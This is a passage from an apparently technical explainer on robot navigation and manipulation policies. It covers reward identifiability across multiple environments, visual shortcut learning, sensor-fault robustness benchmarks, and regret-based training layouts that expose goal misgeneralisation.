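If one layout leaves the reward ambiguous, engineers can collect demonstrations in several. In the worked example, the faulty reward ranks pushing against the wall above taking the detour, so a demonstration of an expert taking the detour after the wall is built rules that reward out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) provides a general framework for this effect, in which each additional source of data can reduce the ambiguity.

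Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition for when two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state it as

rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

|S| is the number of places. P⁰ and P¹ are matrices of the probabilities that each action in each place leads to each next place, and E is a matrix that matches each action to the place where the robot takes it. Each environment alone leaves |S| numbers undetermined. Under this condition, a constant is the only ambiguity that remains when both experts' behaviour is known exactly.

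Moving one wall removes little of the ambiguity about the reward. Suppose again that a blocked move leaves the robot where it is, and that someone closes the doorway between A and D on the six-room floor plan. A shaped reward can explain the expert in both layouts only if its potential is the same in A and D. This reduces the number of undetermined potential values from six to five. The number falls to one only if the doorways that differ between the layouts connect all six rooms, so at least five doorways have to open or close. Fewer changes may be enough if engineers know something else about the reward, such as that it depends only on the robot's location.

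### Too few demonstrations, or layouts that are too similar

The rank condition assumes that engineers know the experts' policies exactly, but in practice they only have a limited number of recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed an example where this makes the condition useless. Two experts in different environments are rewarded for being in the same one of two places. The first expert's actions have no effect on where it goes, and only one of the second expert's actions has even a very slight effect. These environments satisfy the rank condition, but the exact opposite of the true reward explains both experts' behaviour almost perfectly, because neither has much control over where it ends up. In a new environment where the robot can choose to stay in the rewarded place, a policy trained on the reversed reward tries to leave.

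One proposal is to measure how different two environments are by the angle θ between the sets of reward changes that each leaves undetermined. If the inferred reward makes both experts optimal to within a small error, the loss in a new environment is at most proportional to that error divided by sin²(θ/2). Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes this limit about 90 times larger.

The guarantee is still impractical for most robots. With the usual form of entropy regularisation, the limit includes the factor

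|A|^(2+H) × exp(2RH/τ), where H = 1/(1 − γ).

|A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and τ controls how random the expert is. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and R = τ, this factor alone is about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that the result covers the worst case. They also prove a guarantee for a reward inferred from a single expert, but only for environments that are sufficiently similar. A new wall completely changes the outcome of some moves, so this guarantee may not help much.

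One experiment supports the idea that an inferred reward transfers better when the experts' environments differ more. Two experts moved around a grid, one with wind blowing north and the other with wind blowing east. The researchers inferred a reward from 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations, then tested it with wind blowing south and in a windless grid where the actions had swapped meanings. Stronger wind made the two experts' environments more different, and the inferred reward transferred better.

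### Which layouts are worth demonstrating in?

Human demonstrations are expensive, so engineers need to choose layouts carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) proposes a method that repeatedly picks the environment where another demonstration would reveal most about the reward. The paper proves that the error falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, except for a bias from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations in the same environments can't remove that bias.

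The method was tested on 100 random mazes of 49 squares, each with the same three goals but different walls. After 20 demonstrations, the inferred reward was as good as one from 100 demonstrations spread evenly over the mazes. Rewards were scored by their worst result in those same 100 mazes, so the test didn't include new layouts. The version with the theoretical guarantee, which starts by going through the mazes in turn, caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

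The method often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze with all the goals blocked off, the expert moves at random, which shows that the other squares are all worth the same. An engineer choosing layouts by hand would probably leave these mazes out.

To test performance in new environments, Villin and colleagues used randomly generated tasks with 20 states instead of mazes. They measured the worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. The table gives results for two sets of training environments. In the first set, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree. The second set mixed similar and very different environments.

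| Method | Evenly different environments | Mixed environments |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, actively chosen environments | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Inferred reward, environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, copying the expert's policy worked better than inferring a reward and training new policies on it. This undermines the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies, and it agrees with Fu and colleagues' maze results, where the unrestricted reward was no better than the copied policy. Inferring a reward was clearly better only when the demonstrations came from several evenly varied environments, or when the method chose them well.

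These experiments used small environments and rewards that were weighted sums of known features. The method also requires knowing how random the expert's choices are. Villin and colleagues also mention *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies transfer from one environment to a particular target and requires demonstrations that cover the situations the robot will encounter there. If a moved wall sends the robot through rooms the expert never entered, the demonstrations wouldn't meet this requirement.

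Most of these guarantees also assume that the expert pursues the intended objective in every layout. Villin and colleagues, like Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, allow for imperfect experts, but the possible error grows with the expert's mistakes. Demonstrations in more layouts therefore don't help if the "expert" is a robot that always drives to room B. The engineers would need other evidence, such as people's preferences between routes, to find out that the robot should have gone somewhere else.

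## Visual shortcuts and changes of sensor

A robot can also fail in a building whose walls and doorways haven't moved. Repainting a room or lowering the robot's camera can make a policy that used to work drive the robot to the wrong place or into a chair. The policy may have relied on a visual cue that is now misleading, in which case engineers have to remove the correlation between the cue and the task from the training data. Or the new images may be too different from the ones it trained on, in which case more varied images or a better visual network may be enough.

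The standard reference on the first problem, shortcut learning, is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) applies its idea to robots.

Gerigk and colleagues use a test that distinguishes failures caused by shortcuts from failures caused by unfamiliar input. For example, a robot might have learned "go to the kitchen" only with red kitchens and "go to the bedroom" only with green bedrooms. The test swaps the colours. A policy that follows the instruction still reaches the right room, one that follows the colour goes to the wrong room, and one that the new images confuse may reach neither. The last two have the same success rate, so Gerigk and colleagues also measure how often the policy attempts the task that the cue suggests, which they call the shortcut rate.

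### Searching for a wall colour

In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) added a cue of this kind to simulated houses. Each house had a kitchen with red walls, a bedroom with green walls and a living room with blue walls. The agent had to find one of nine objects, such as a fridge in the kitchen or a bed in the bedroom, and stop within 1 m of it with the object in view. The researchers made all objects of one kind look the same and removed windows and wall decorations, so that only the layout varied between the 20 training houses.

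They then tested the agent in five new layouts, with 1,080 episodes per test set. With the familiar colours, it succeeded 68% of the time. When they repainted only the room that contained the target, success fell to 30% and SPL from 0.39 to 0.13.

This drop may only mean that a kitchen with green walls confused the agent, since no other room had the colour it had learned. Better evidence that the agent was looking for a colour comes from tests in which the researchers repainted other rooms as well. In some of these tests, which they call deceptive, they gave a wrong room the colour that the target's room had in training. In the others, no room had that colour. All of these houses were equally unfamiliar in that rooms had the wrong colours, but the agent did worst in the deceptive ones.

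The agent also ended deceptive episodes sooner. In one, the target was in the bedroom, but the agent went to a living room with green walls and stopped when it saw the sofa, without searching the bedroom. When no room had the learned colour, it explored much of the house before failing. The deceptive failures look like goal misgeneralisation. Training rewarded the agent for finding the object, and it could still navigate the house, but it looked in the wrong room.

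Hoftijzer and colleagues chose wall colour as a simple proof of concept, and in their training houses it was a perfect cue. Ordinary training sets contain weaker cues. For instance, in the generated houses the team started from, small objects such as pens always lie on larger ones such as desks, so an agent might never learn to look for a pen on the floor.

### Describing the cue in words

Engineers can usually remove a colour cue by randomising the colours in the simulator. This is harder when the training houses are scans of real buildings, so Hoftijzer and colleagues changed the agent's features instead of its images. The agent used CLIP, a network that converts images and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and its description. At each training step, they changed the image's list I to

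I + α(Tᵢ − Tⱼ)

where Tᵢ and Tⱼ are CLIP's lists for two descriptions, such as "a photo of a blue wall" and "a photo of a green wall", and α sets the size of the change. The result should resemble the same room with blue walls instead of green. Three colours give six possible differences, and the program picked one at random each time, so the wall colour no longer reliably indicated the room. Training took 90 GPU-hours instead of 88.

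The method worked only with a version of the agent designed to accept new kinds of target, and that version was already weaker than the one in the first test.

| Agent | Familiar colours | Target's room repainted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of targets, no remedy | 68% | 30% |
| Open to new targets, no remedy | 45% | 14% |
| Open to new targets, with remedy | 39% | 30% |

The remedy more than doubled success in repainted rooms and lowered it by 6 percentage points with familiar colours. But the stronger version, without the remedy, also scored 30% in the repainted rooms and did much better in the familiar houses. The experiment therefore shows that the idea works, but not that it produces the best agent. The remedy also requires an engineer to know about the cue and describe it, and the researchers tuned α for this particular cue.

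### Following instructions in unfamiliar houses

Hoftijzer and colleagues knew the cue in their experiment because they had planted it, but Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020) had to look for one in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*. They studied agents that follow written directions, such as "Go outside the dining room and turn left". In the Room-to-Room benchmark, each house is a graph of viewpoints with a panoramic image at each, and the agent moves from one viewpoint to the next. Nearly all earlier agents had done better in houses they had trained in, typically by 10 to 31 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' own agent succeeded in 56.1% of episodes in familiar houses and 47.5% in new ones.

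They first considered the instructions, since directions for a new house might use unfamiliar phrases. The agent did better when an instruction resembled one from training. But among instructions that were equally similar to the training set, it still did better in familiar houses, so wording couldn't explain the gap.

Next, they blanked out the images, leaving the agent with only the instructions and the graph. It succeeded 38.5% of the time in familiar houses and 41.0% in new ones. Since the agent lost its advantage in familiar houses, memorising which viewpoints connect can't be the main problem. The images raised its success rate by 17.6 points in the training houses but only 6.5 in new ones.

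Zhang and colleagues then replaced the image features the agent normally received with inputs that described only what was in the picture. The original features, 2,048 per image from the image-recognition network ResNet, carry a lot of detail about textures and colours.

| Description of each view | Familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 41.0% |
| 2,048 ResNet features | 56.1% | 47.5% |
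| Probabilities of 1,000 object labels | 47.1% | 48.2% |
| Areas covered by 152 kinds of detected object | 55.9% | 50.0% |
| Areas of 42 classes, estimated by a small network | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| Areas of 42 classes, from the dataset's own labels | 55.6% | 56.2% |

The researchers conclude that the agent relied too much on low-level appearance. Houses and rooms have their own styles, so a sofa in a new house has the same label but different features. The improvement from 47.5% to 53.3% in new houses supports this, particularly because the small network estimated the areas from the same ResNet features and so gave the agent less information.

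The gap between familiar and new houses is a less reliable measure. On a related benchmark, Room-for-Room, the object labels reduced the gap from 23.9 points to 0.2, mainly because success in familiar houses fell from 54.6% to 28.7%. Success in new houses also fell slightly.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the agent followed misleading cues or couldn't interpret new ones. An agent that had learned "turn left at the striped wallpaper" would be misled if a new house had similar wallpaper in another place, and would get no help if the house had none. The published results count successes but don't record which wrong turns the agents took. They also don't separate the effect of the kind of detail from the effect of the amount, since 42 numbers give an agent less to memorise than 2,048.

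Familiar images also help within a single house. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on some floors of houses, then measured their success rate elsewhere. It was 62.5% on routes that crossed the training routes, 47.8% on other floors of the same houses, and 42.4% in new houses. Most of the drop therefore occurred within the same houses. A robot trained on the ground floor of an office may need nearly as much further testing upstairs as in a different office.

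The way researchers split their data can hide this problem. In Touchdown, a benchmark of street navigation, the agent completed 15.0% of tasks in the original development set and 14.2% in the test set, but both sets covered the same parts of the city as the training set. When the researchers split the city by latitude instead, the agent completed 17.5% of tasks in the part it had trained in and 5.3% in the other part.

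### When the camera identifies the task

The next experiments concern robot arms, not navigation, but they are relevant because engineers increasingly train one policy on recordings from many teams, and each team tends to have its own rooms, cameras and tasks. A policy trained this way can learn to match an image to the team whose recordings it resembles, and repeat what that team's robot usually did.

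*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings. Each dataset had far less visual variety than the image collections used to train vision models, and the datasets barely overlapped. This probably explains why three policies trained on the collection failed when told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another dataset.

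To explain this, Xing and colleagues calculated how much an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera position, reveals about a relevant one u, such as the task:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is entropy, which measures variety in bits, and I is the information that u and v share. If two datasets of equal size have no tasks or camera positions in common, this becomes

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and camera positions within the two datasets. With one task and one camera position in each, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the camera position identifies the task and the policy can ignore its instructions. With four equally common tasks and four camera positions in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī is 1/3. The camera still shows which dataset an episode belongs to, but this only narrows eight tasks down to four, and the policy needs the instruction to choose between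 them.

Overlap between the datasets should help more directly. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on Ī that falls to zero when both datasets contain all the same tasks and camera positions. This limit can't hold in general, because the proportions also matter. Suppose task 1 and camera 1 each appear in 90% of the first dataset's episodes, independently of each other, and task 2 and camera 2 each appear in 90% of the second's. Ī is then 0.32, even though both datasets contain both tasks and both camera positions. The limit presumably requires an extra assumption, such as equal proportions of all tasks and camera positions within each dataset. People collecting data may therefore need more than a few recordings of each task from each camera.

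In simulated experiments, when two datasets each had more variety or their camera positions were closer together, policies stopped relying on camera position and began to succeed on new combinations of task and position. The shortcut faded first, so at an intermediate stage policies no longer did the wrong task but couldn't yet do the right one. However, when the researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, one policy's success on new combinations fell to zero.

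They also tested this on a physical robot arm. They trained the policy π0 on one object filmed from one camera and a second object filmed from another, then asked it for each object while showing it the view from the other camera. People scored how strongly the policy followed the camera instead of the instruction.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from its own camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
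| The same, plus a third object from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object worked well even though the robot never saw either original object from the other one's camera. It was enough that the robot could no longer always tell the task from the camera view. A navigation team could try the same approach. If a robot's recordings show it driving to the kitchen only in one building and to the exit only in another, adding recordings of a third destination in both buildings might teach it to follow the instruction. This hasn't been shown for navigation, where the route also changes with the building.

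### Making the cue less convenient

New recordings are expensive, so researchers have also tried to weaken cues during training. Gerigk and colleagues' method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts from the image features alone which task the robot is doing. The visual part of the policy gets the opposite training signal, which pushes it toward features that make the classifier fail. The instruction then becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the image.

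Their main test again used robot arms. In training, each of two simulated tasks had its own camera angle, and the test swapped the angles. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Policy | Familiar pairs, before → after | Swapped pairs, before → after | Shortcut rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% → 74% | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% → 66% | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% |
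| MiniVLA | 50% → 44% | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% |
| π0 | 70% → 69% | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| π0.5 | 66% → 45% | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |

All five policies had similarly poor success rates before scrubbing, but their shortcut rates show that they did not all have the same problem. π0 nearly always did the task that went with the camera angle, while SmolVLA failed 90% of the time but never did that task. SmolVLA seems to have failed because the input was unfamiliar. Scrubbing still helped it, so an improvement after scrubbing doesn't prove that a shortcut caused the failures.

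The policies trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone can't account for the differences. SmolVLA-V1 differs from SmolVLA only in its pre-trained vision-language model. The general ability of that model didn't predict the results either. A version built on Qwen2.5-VL had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark scores of the models tried.

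Gerigk and colleagues traced the shortcut through the networks by blocking one source of information at a time. In the early layers, the images shifted the planned action towards the cue. Later layers in SmolVLA used the instruction to correct this, but in the policies that took shortcuts the correction was weak or in the wrong direction. Scrubbing didn't delete the cue, since simple probes could still read the task from the image features after training. Probes could similarly detect distant cheese in the maze network, which hardly used this information.

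The method also worked on a physical two-armed robot that had to put a cup on its left or right. In training, the cup's colour and a towel in the background always went with one side. When these pairings were swapped, SmolVLA-V1 followed the visual cues in every trial, but after scrubbing it followed the instruction in every trial. The test used one trained policy of each kind, with 20 trials per combination.

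The main practical difficulty is choosing how strongly to scrub. The researchers set the strength for each policy partly by the policy's success on swapped pairs, which an engineer can test only after identifying the cue. They acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to set it from familiar conditions alone. Results also varied between runs. In one of the three π0.5 runs, the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%.

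*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for reducing shortcut learning that doesn't require engineers to identify the cue. People mark the parts of an image that matter, such as the robot and the object it has to handle, and a small network learns to mark new images the same way. During training, the policy gets a penalty when its attention (the weights it gives to different parts of the image) falls outside the marked parts. After training, the robot runs without the marking network.

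They tested π0.5 on a physical arm in five tasks, such as assembling a drawer and folding cloth, with 30 trials per task and condition. Average success rose from 60% to 69% in familiar scenes, and from 27% to 53% with distractions such as spare furniture parts on the table. Drawer assembly with distractions improved from 30% to 67%.

These are large gains, but the evidence that they come from removing shortcuts is weaker than in Gerigk and colleagues' tests. The spare parts had never accompanied a different task in training, so they weren't a misleading cue and may simply have been unfamiliar clutter. The attention measurements don't establish whether shortcuts were the cause. In simulation, the ordinary policy's attention overlapped with the marked regions about as poorly in familiar scenes (0.170, where 1 is perfect) as in unfamiliar ones (0.159), although the policy was much more successful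 in the familiar scenes. The remedy raised the overlap above 0.9, but it trains the policy's attention to match such regions.

Gerigk and colleagues also tried to control attention directly by penalising any attention to images. This raised the instruction's share of influence above 90%, but π0 still followed the cue in 68% of swapped tests. Sun and colleagues' penalty is different because it guides where in the image the policy looks. Still, Gerigk and colleagues' result is a reason to judge a policy by what it does when the cues are swapped instead of by its attention maps.

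### A camera at half the height

For an arm above a table, the camera position should make no difference to which task the robot does. A driving robot has a harder problem because the meaning of its images depends on where the camera is. Suppose a level camera is at height h above a flat floor. The point where an obstacle meets the floor appears at an angle θ below the horizon, and its distance is

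d = h / tan θ

A policy trained with its camera at 1.0 m can learn to estimate the distance to an obstacle as 1.0 / tan θ, where θ is the angle of the obstacle's base below the horizontal. If the camera is then mounted at 0.5 m, an obstacle 1 m away appears at about 27 degrees, where tan θ is 0.5, and the policy estimates its distance as 1.0 / 0.5 = 2 m. Every estimate is the true distance multiplied by the old camera height divided by the new one. If the policy had learned to brake at 0.8 m, it would now begin braking at 0.4 m.

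Raising the camera is safer than lowering it but can still stop the robot from working. With a camera twice as high as in training, a doorway 2 m away appears to be 1 m away, and a robot with a cautious policy may turn back from gaps it could pass through.

Tilting the camera causes a different pattern of errors. If a camera mounted 1.0 m above the floor points 5 degrees too low, everything appears 5 degrees higher in the image. An obstacle 1 m away then seems to be at 1.2 m, and one 4 m away seems to be at 6.3 m. A robot with this fault might stop correctly in front of a box but misjudge which of two distant openings is closer.

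A narrower field of view makes things look nearer. Halving a camera's angle from 79 to 39.5 degrees, with the same number of pixels, moves each point 2.3 times further from the centre of the image. A policy that estimates distance from the pixel row would then estimate 2 m for an obstacle 4.6 m away. For a level camera 1.0 m above the floor, the nearest visible floor also moves from 1.2 m away to 2.8 m, so low obstacles disappear from view before the robot reaches them.

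The height rule fits the definition of a shortcut. It is perfectly accurate in training, easy to learn, and wrong as soon as the camera moves. A rule that works at any height does exist. If the robot drives 0.25 m straight towards the obstacle and the angle changes from θ₁ to θ₂, the distance before the move was

d = 0.25 × tan θ₂ / (tan θ₂ − tan θ₁)

The camera height cancels out. For the lowered camera, the tangents are 0.5 and 0.667, which give the correct answer of 1 m. A policy with memory could learn this rule. But if the camera height is fixed, both rules give the same answer in every training episode, and the height rule needs only one image. The reward can't favour the general rule until the training robots have cameras at different heights.

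Engineers could test whether a policy uses the height rule by recording its stopping distances at three or four camera heights. If it does, it should stop too late with a lower camera and too early with a higher one, by a predictable amount. If it fails only because the viewpoint is unfamiliar, its errors should have no such pattern. These measurements would be much more informative than a drop in the success rate.

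### Dirty lenses and faulty motors

Cameras also get dirty, lose focus or stop working. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested agents trained on clean images in 60 simulated flats. The tests took place in 15 new flats, with about 1,100 episodes for each of two tasks, reaching given coordinates and finding an object. They included four faults in how the robot moved and seven visual faults, such as a cracked lens, motion blur, poor lighting and a halved field of view.

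Both kinds of agent did significantly worse, especially when several faults occurred together. They collided more often and had trouble ending episodes successfully. Performance fell less for agents that also had an undamaged depth sensor. Training on altered images helped, and so did letting the agent adapt in the new flat for about 166,000 steps without reward, but neither restored the original performance.

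Much of this can happen without a navigation shortcut. The researchers also tested ResNet-18, the image-recognition network that the agents used for vision, on ordinary photographs with the same faults. It named the object correctly 69.8% of the time with clean images, 57.7% with a cracked lens, 35.8% in poor light and 7.8% with speckle noise. A network that can hardly recognise anything will probably give the policy poor information, whatever rule the policy has learned. But these scores don't directly predict navigation results, because the faults affected navigation differently from object recognition.

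The movement faults are a clearer case of lost skill. In one test, the robot drifted 10 degrees to the left or right whenever it drove forward, which moved it about 4 cm sideways for each 25 cm step. After 5 m without correction, it would be 0.87 m off course. An agent with GPS and compass readings can correct this drift, but the agents searching for objects had no such readings.

In another test, the robot could turn in only one direction. It could still face any direction, but a 30-degree left turn now took 11 turns to the right. A policy that had always turned the short way might keep trying the disabled turn, even though its goal and its representation of the room would be correct. Similarly, an agent trained with wall sliding keeps driving into a wall that now stops it.

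### Which agents tolerate a damaged sensor?

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with seven newer agents, three that follow instructions and four that search for objects. It added faults in the depth sensor, which simulators such as Habitat normally treat as perfect. A real depth sensor can return nothing for a glass door, or give too large a distance near a corner because the light has bounced twice.

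To compare agents of different ability, they calculated the average share of its normal performance that each one kept:

PRS = (1/K) Σ mₖ / m₀

Here m₀ is an agent's success rate or SPL with clean input, mₖ is the same measure under fault k, and K is the number of faults. An agent that succeeds in 50% of episodes with clean input, and in 40% and 30% under two faults, scores 0.7. A weak agent can score well because the score is relative to its own performance with clean input, so the score is useful only alongside the actual success rates.

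Blurred images, lens flare and splashes on the lens reduced success by about 6–7% on average. Losing whole frames reduced it by 22–27% for agents that used only a colour camera. Of two agents that also used depth, one had a 15% drop in success and the other had none. Poor lighting with camera noise caused the largest drops for the colour-only agents, up to about 31%.

VLFM, an object-search agent, was the most robust, scoring 0.94. NaVid and Uni-NaVid, which follow instructions using colour video, scored 0.62 and 0.64. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to VLFM's design, which builds a map from depth and separately uses a pre-trained vision-language model to decide where to explore. This explanation is plausible, since darkening the colour image doesn't affect a map built from depth. But the agents also did different tasks with different sensors and models, so the comparison can't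 show how much the separate map contributed.

These tests also don't show that VLFM has learned fewer shortcuts. A black frame carries no misleading cue, and an agent with a second sensor can navigate by that sensor instead, whatever rules it has learned. The same agent might still look for a fridge wherever the floor has tiles. To check for such shortcuts, researchers would have to combine these tests with a planted cue, such as the repainted rooms.

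Jiang and colleagues also ran agents on a physical mobile robot and found that their remedies, which included training on damaged images, made the agents more robust to these faults. Tests on physical robots are harder to interpret when several things change at once, as they did in Lee and colleagues' test of a wheeled robot. Running that robot in one building with two camera mounts would show how much of the increase in collisions came from the camera.

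## Choosing training layouts that expose a wrong goal

Repainting a room or swapping two camera angles exposes a shortcut only if an engineer already suspects which cue the policy relies on. A training program can instead search for layouts in which the current policy does much worse than it could. This doesn't require guessing the cue, but the program needs access to layouts in which following the cue doesn't lead to the goal.

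### Average return and worst-case regret

The standard way to vary training layouts is domain randomisation. For each update, the program generates a batch of levels from a fixed distribution and adjusts the policy to raise its average return. If 1% of the levels separate the goal from a proxy, they make up about 1% of each batch however badly the policy does in them, so following the proxy reduces the average return only slightly.

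A policy's regret in a level is the best return attainable there minus its own return. Suppose a generator produces 100 versions of the six-room floor plan, 99 with the goal in room B and one with the goal in room F, and reaching the goal gives a return of 1. One policy always drives to room B and never crashes. Another drives to the goal wherever it is, but crashes in 2% of its runs.

| Policy | Average return | Largest regret in any layout |
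|---|---|---|
| Always drives to B | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Drives to the goal, sometimes crashes | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training on average return favours the first policy. Training to minimise worst-case regret, the minimax regret objective, strongly favours the second.

Dennis and colleagues introduced regret-based training in 2020 as a form of unsupervised environment design, in which a program chooses the training levels. In their method, a level designer learns to produce levels where the current policy has high regret. Some later methods search for such levels by repeating four steps:

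1. Propose new levels, either by generating them or by editing old ones.
2. Run the current policy in each level and estimate its regret.
3. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a buffer.
4. Train the policy on levels from the buffer and update their estimates.

If the policy always drives to B, the layout with the goal in F has a regret of 1 and stays in the buffer. Once the policy learns to find the goal there, the layout's regret falls and other layouts replace it in the buffer.

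Choosing the levels with the lowest return, though simpler, doesn't work because it favors unsolvable levels. If walls completely enclose the goal, every policy gets a return of 0, so this rule selects the level even though there is nothing to learn from it. Regret-based training ignores the level because the best possible return is also 0, which makes the regret 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the lowest-return rule in their corner-cheese mazes. In most settings, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the buffer, and the mouse did badly even in ordinary mazes.

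### What the guarantee covers

The same researchers had proved that a policy can come within a small margin ε of the best average return and still pursue the proxy. Their second theorem is about a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible. In deployment, this policy loses at most ε, whatever mixture of levels it encounters. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy observes the whole level, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
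2. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level.
3. Its average regret over any mixture of levels is then also at most ε.

In the earlier example, a policy within 0.01 of the best average return could lose more than 0.45 in deployment. With a worst-case margin of 0.01, it could lose at most 0.01. The comparison is a little unfair because the worst-case margin is much harder to reach. It rules out complete failure in every level, whereas the average margin allows it in 1% of them. The theorem shows that minimax regret is a suitable objective, but not that training will achieve it.

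If the program misses the highest-regret levels by up to δ, the possible loss grows to ε + δ. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes a related guarantee for a game between the policy and the level designer. It states that, under certain conditions on the reward, a policy that reaches equilibrium with the designer can solve every solvable level.

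Most robots can't observe the whole layout, which weakens the first step of the proof. A robot that doesn't know which of two rooms contains the goal will sometimes search the wrong one first, so some regret is unavoidable. Suppose the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0.30, but the deployment layouts are less ambiguous and allow an average regret of 0.05. The guarantee then permits a loss of 0.25 + ε, because reducing regret in a layout where it is already below 0.30 doesn't improve the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that would keep reducing regret in the other layouts once it can't be reduced in the worst ones.

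### Mice, dishes and rare levels

Their experiments used 13 × 13 grids with walls placed at random. The mouse's network received the complete level, as the theorem requires.

| Task | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
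| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The researchers compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods. PLR⊥ trains the mouse only on levels from a buffer of 4,096 and uses newly generated levels only to estimate regret. ACCEL also makes 12 small random edits to levels it has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and considers adding the edited copies to the buffer. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

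Each method used two estimates of regret. The simple estimate subtracted the mouse's current average return in a level from the highest return it had achieved there. The other subtracted the same average from the best possible return, which a graph algorithm calculated exactly. If the shortest path to the cheese takes d steps, the best possible return is γᵈ⁻¹, or 0.98 for 20 steps at γ = 0.999. For keys and chests, calculating it required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection in every level.

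In the corner task, all the regret-based methods trained mice to pursue the cheese when just 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact best returns worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. A run at that share generates only about 16 distinguishing levels, by a rough calculation from the published settings, but ACCEL can fill much of its buffer with edited copies of the few it finds.

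The other mice scored low because they pursued the wrong goal. They still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish. Longer training did not make up for a poorer choice of levels. At the lowest shares of distinguishing levels in the dish task, domain randomisation was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

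The 1% and 10% thresholds depend on the set-up, though, and aren't general rules. The researchers deliberately made the dish easier to learn by giving the mouse its position in six input channels and the cheese's position in only one. When they used a single channel for each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at low shares. This doesn't undermine the comparison between methods.

Regret-based training also left some policies with blind spots, cheese positions where the mouse did badly even though it had learned to find cheese in most others. The researchers found these in one test by keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moving the cheese to each of 122 positions.

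The clearest failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the simple estimate did worse than domain randomisation. When there are only three chests, a mouse that wastes time on keys seldom gets a high return by chance. The highest return so far is therefore close to the current average, so the estimated regret is small even though the true regret is large. ACCEL then filled its buffer with copies of the wrong levels.

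### Can a program recognise high regret?

Exact best returns are rarely available outside small grids. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *TRACED* (2025) describe the usual substitutes for them. The last column of this table is inferred from how each substitute works, not from experiments.

| Method or score | How it works | If the policy reliably pursues the wrong goal |
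|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Trains a second policy and compares returns | Misses the error if both policies learned the same proxy |
| FARR | Trains a policy to solve each level it evaluates | Can find the error, at the cost of a training run per level |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | Uses the highest return so far in the level | Needs at least one accidental success |
| Positive value loss | Averages how far results exceed the critic's predictions, counting shortfalls as 0 | Can be near 0, because the policy gets less than predicted |
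| Learnability | p(1 − p), where p is the success rate | Exactly 0 if the policy never succeeds |

In a small maze, a mouse heading for the corner is fairly likely to find the cheese by accident at some point. If it does so in 1% of its attempts at a level, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. From then on, the best return so far is close to 1 and the estimated regret is high. This may be why the simple estimate worked better with cheese than with chests.

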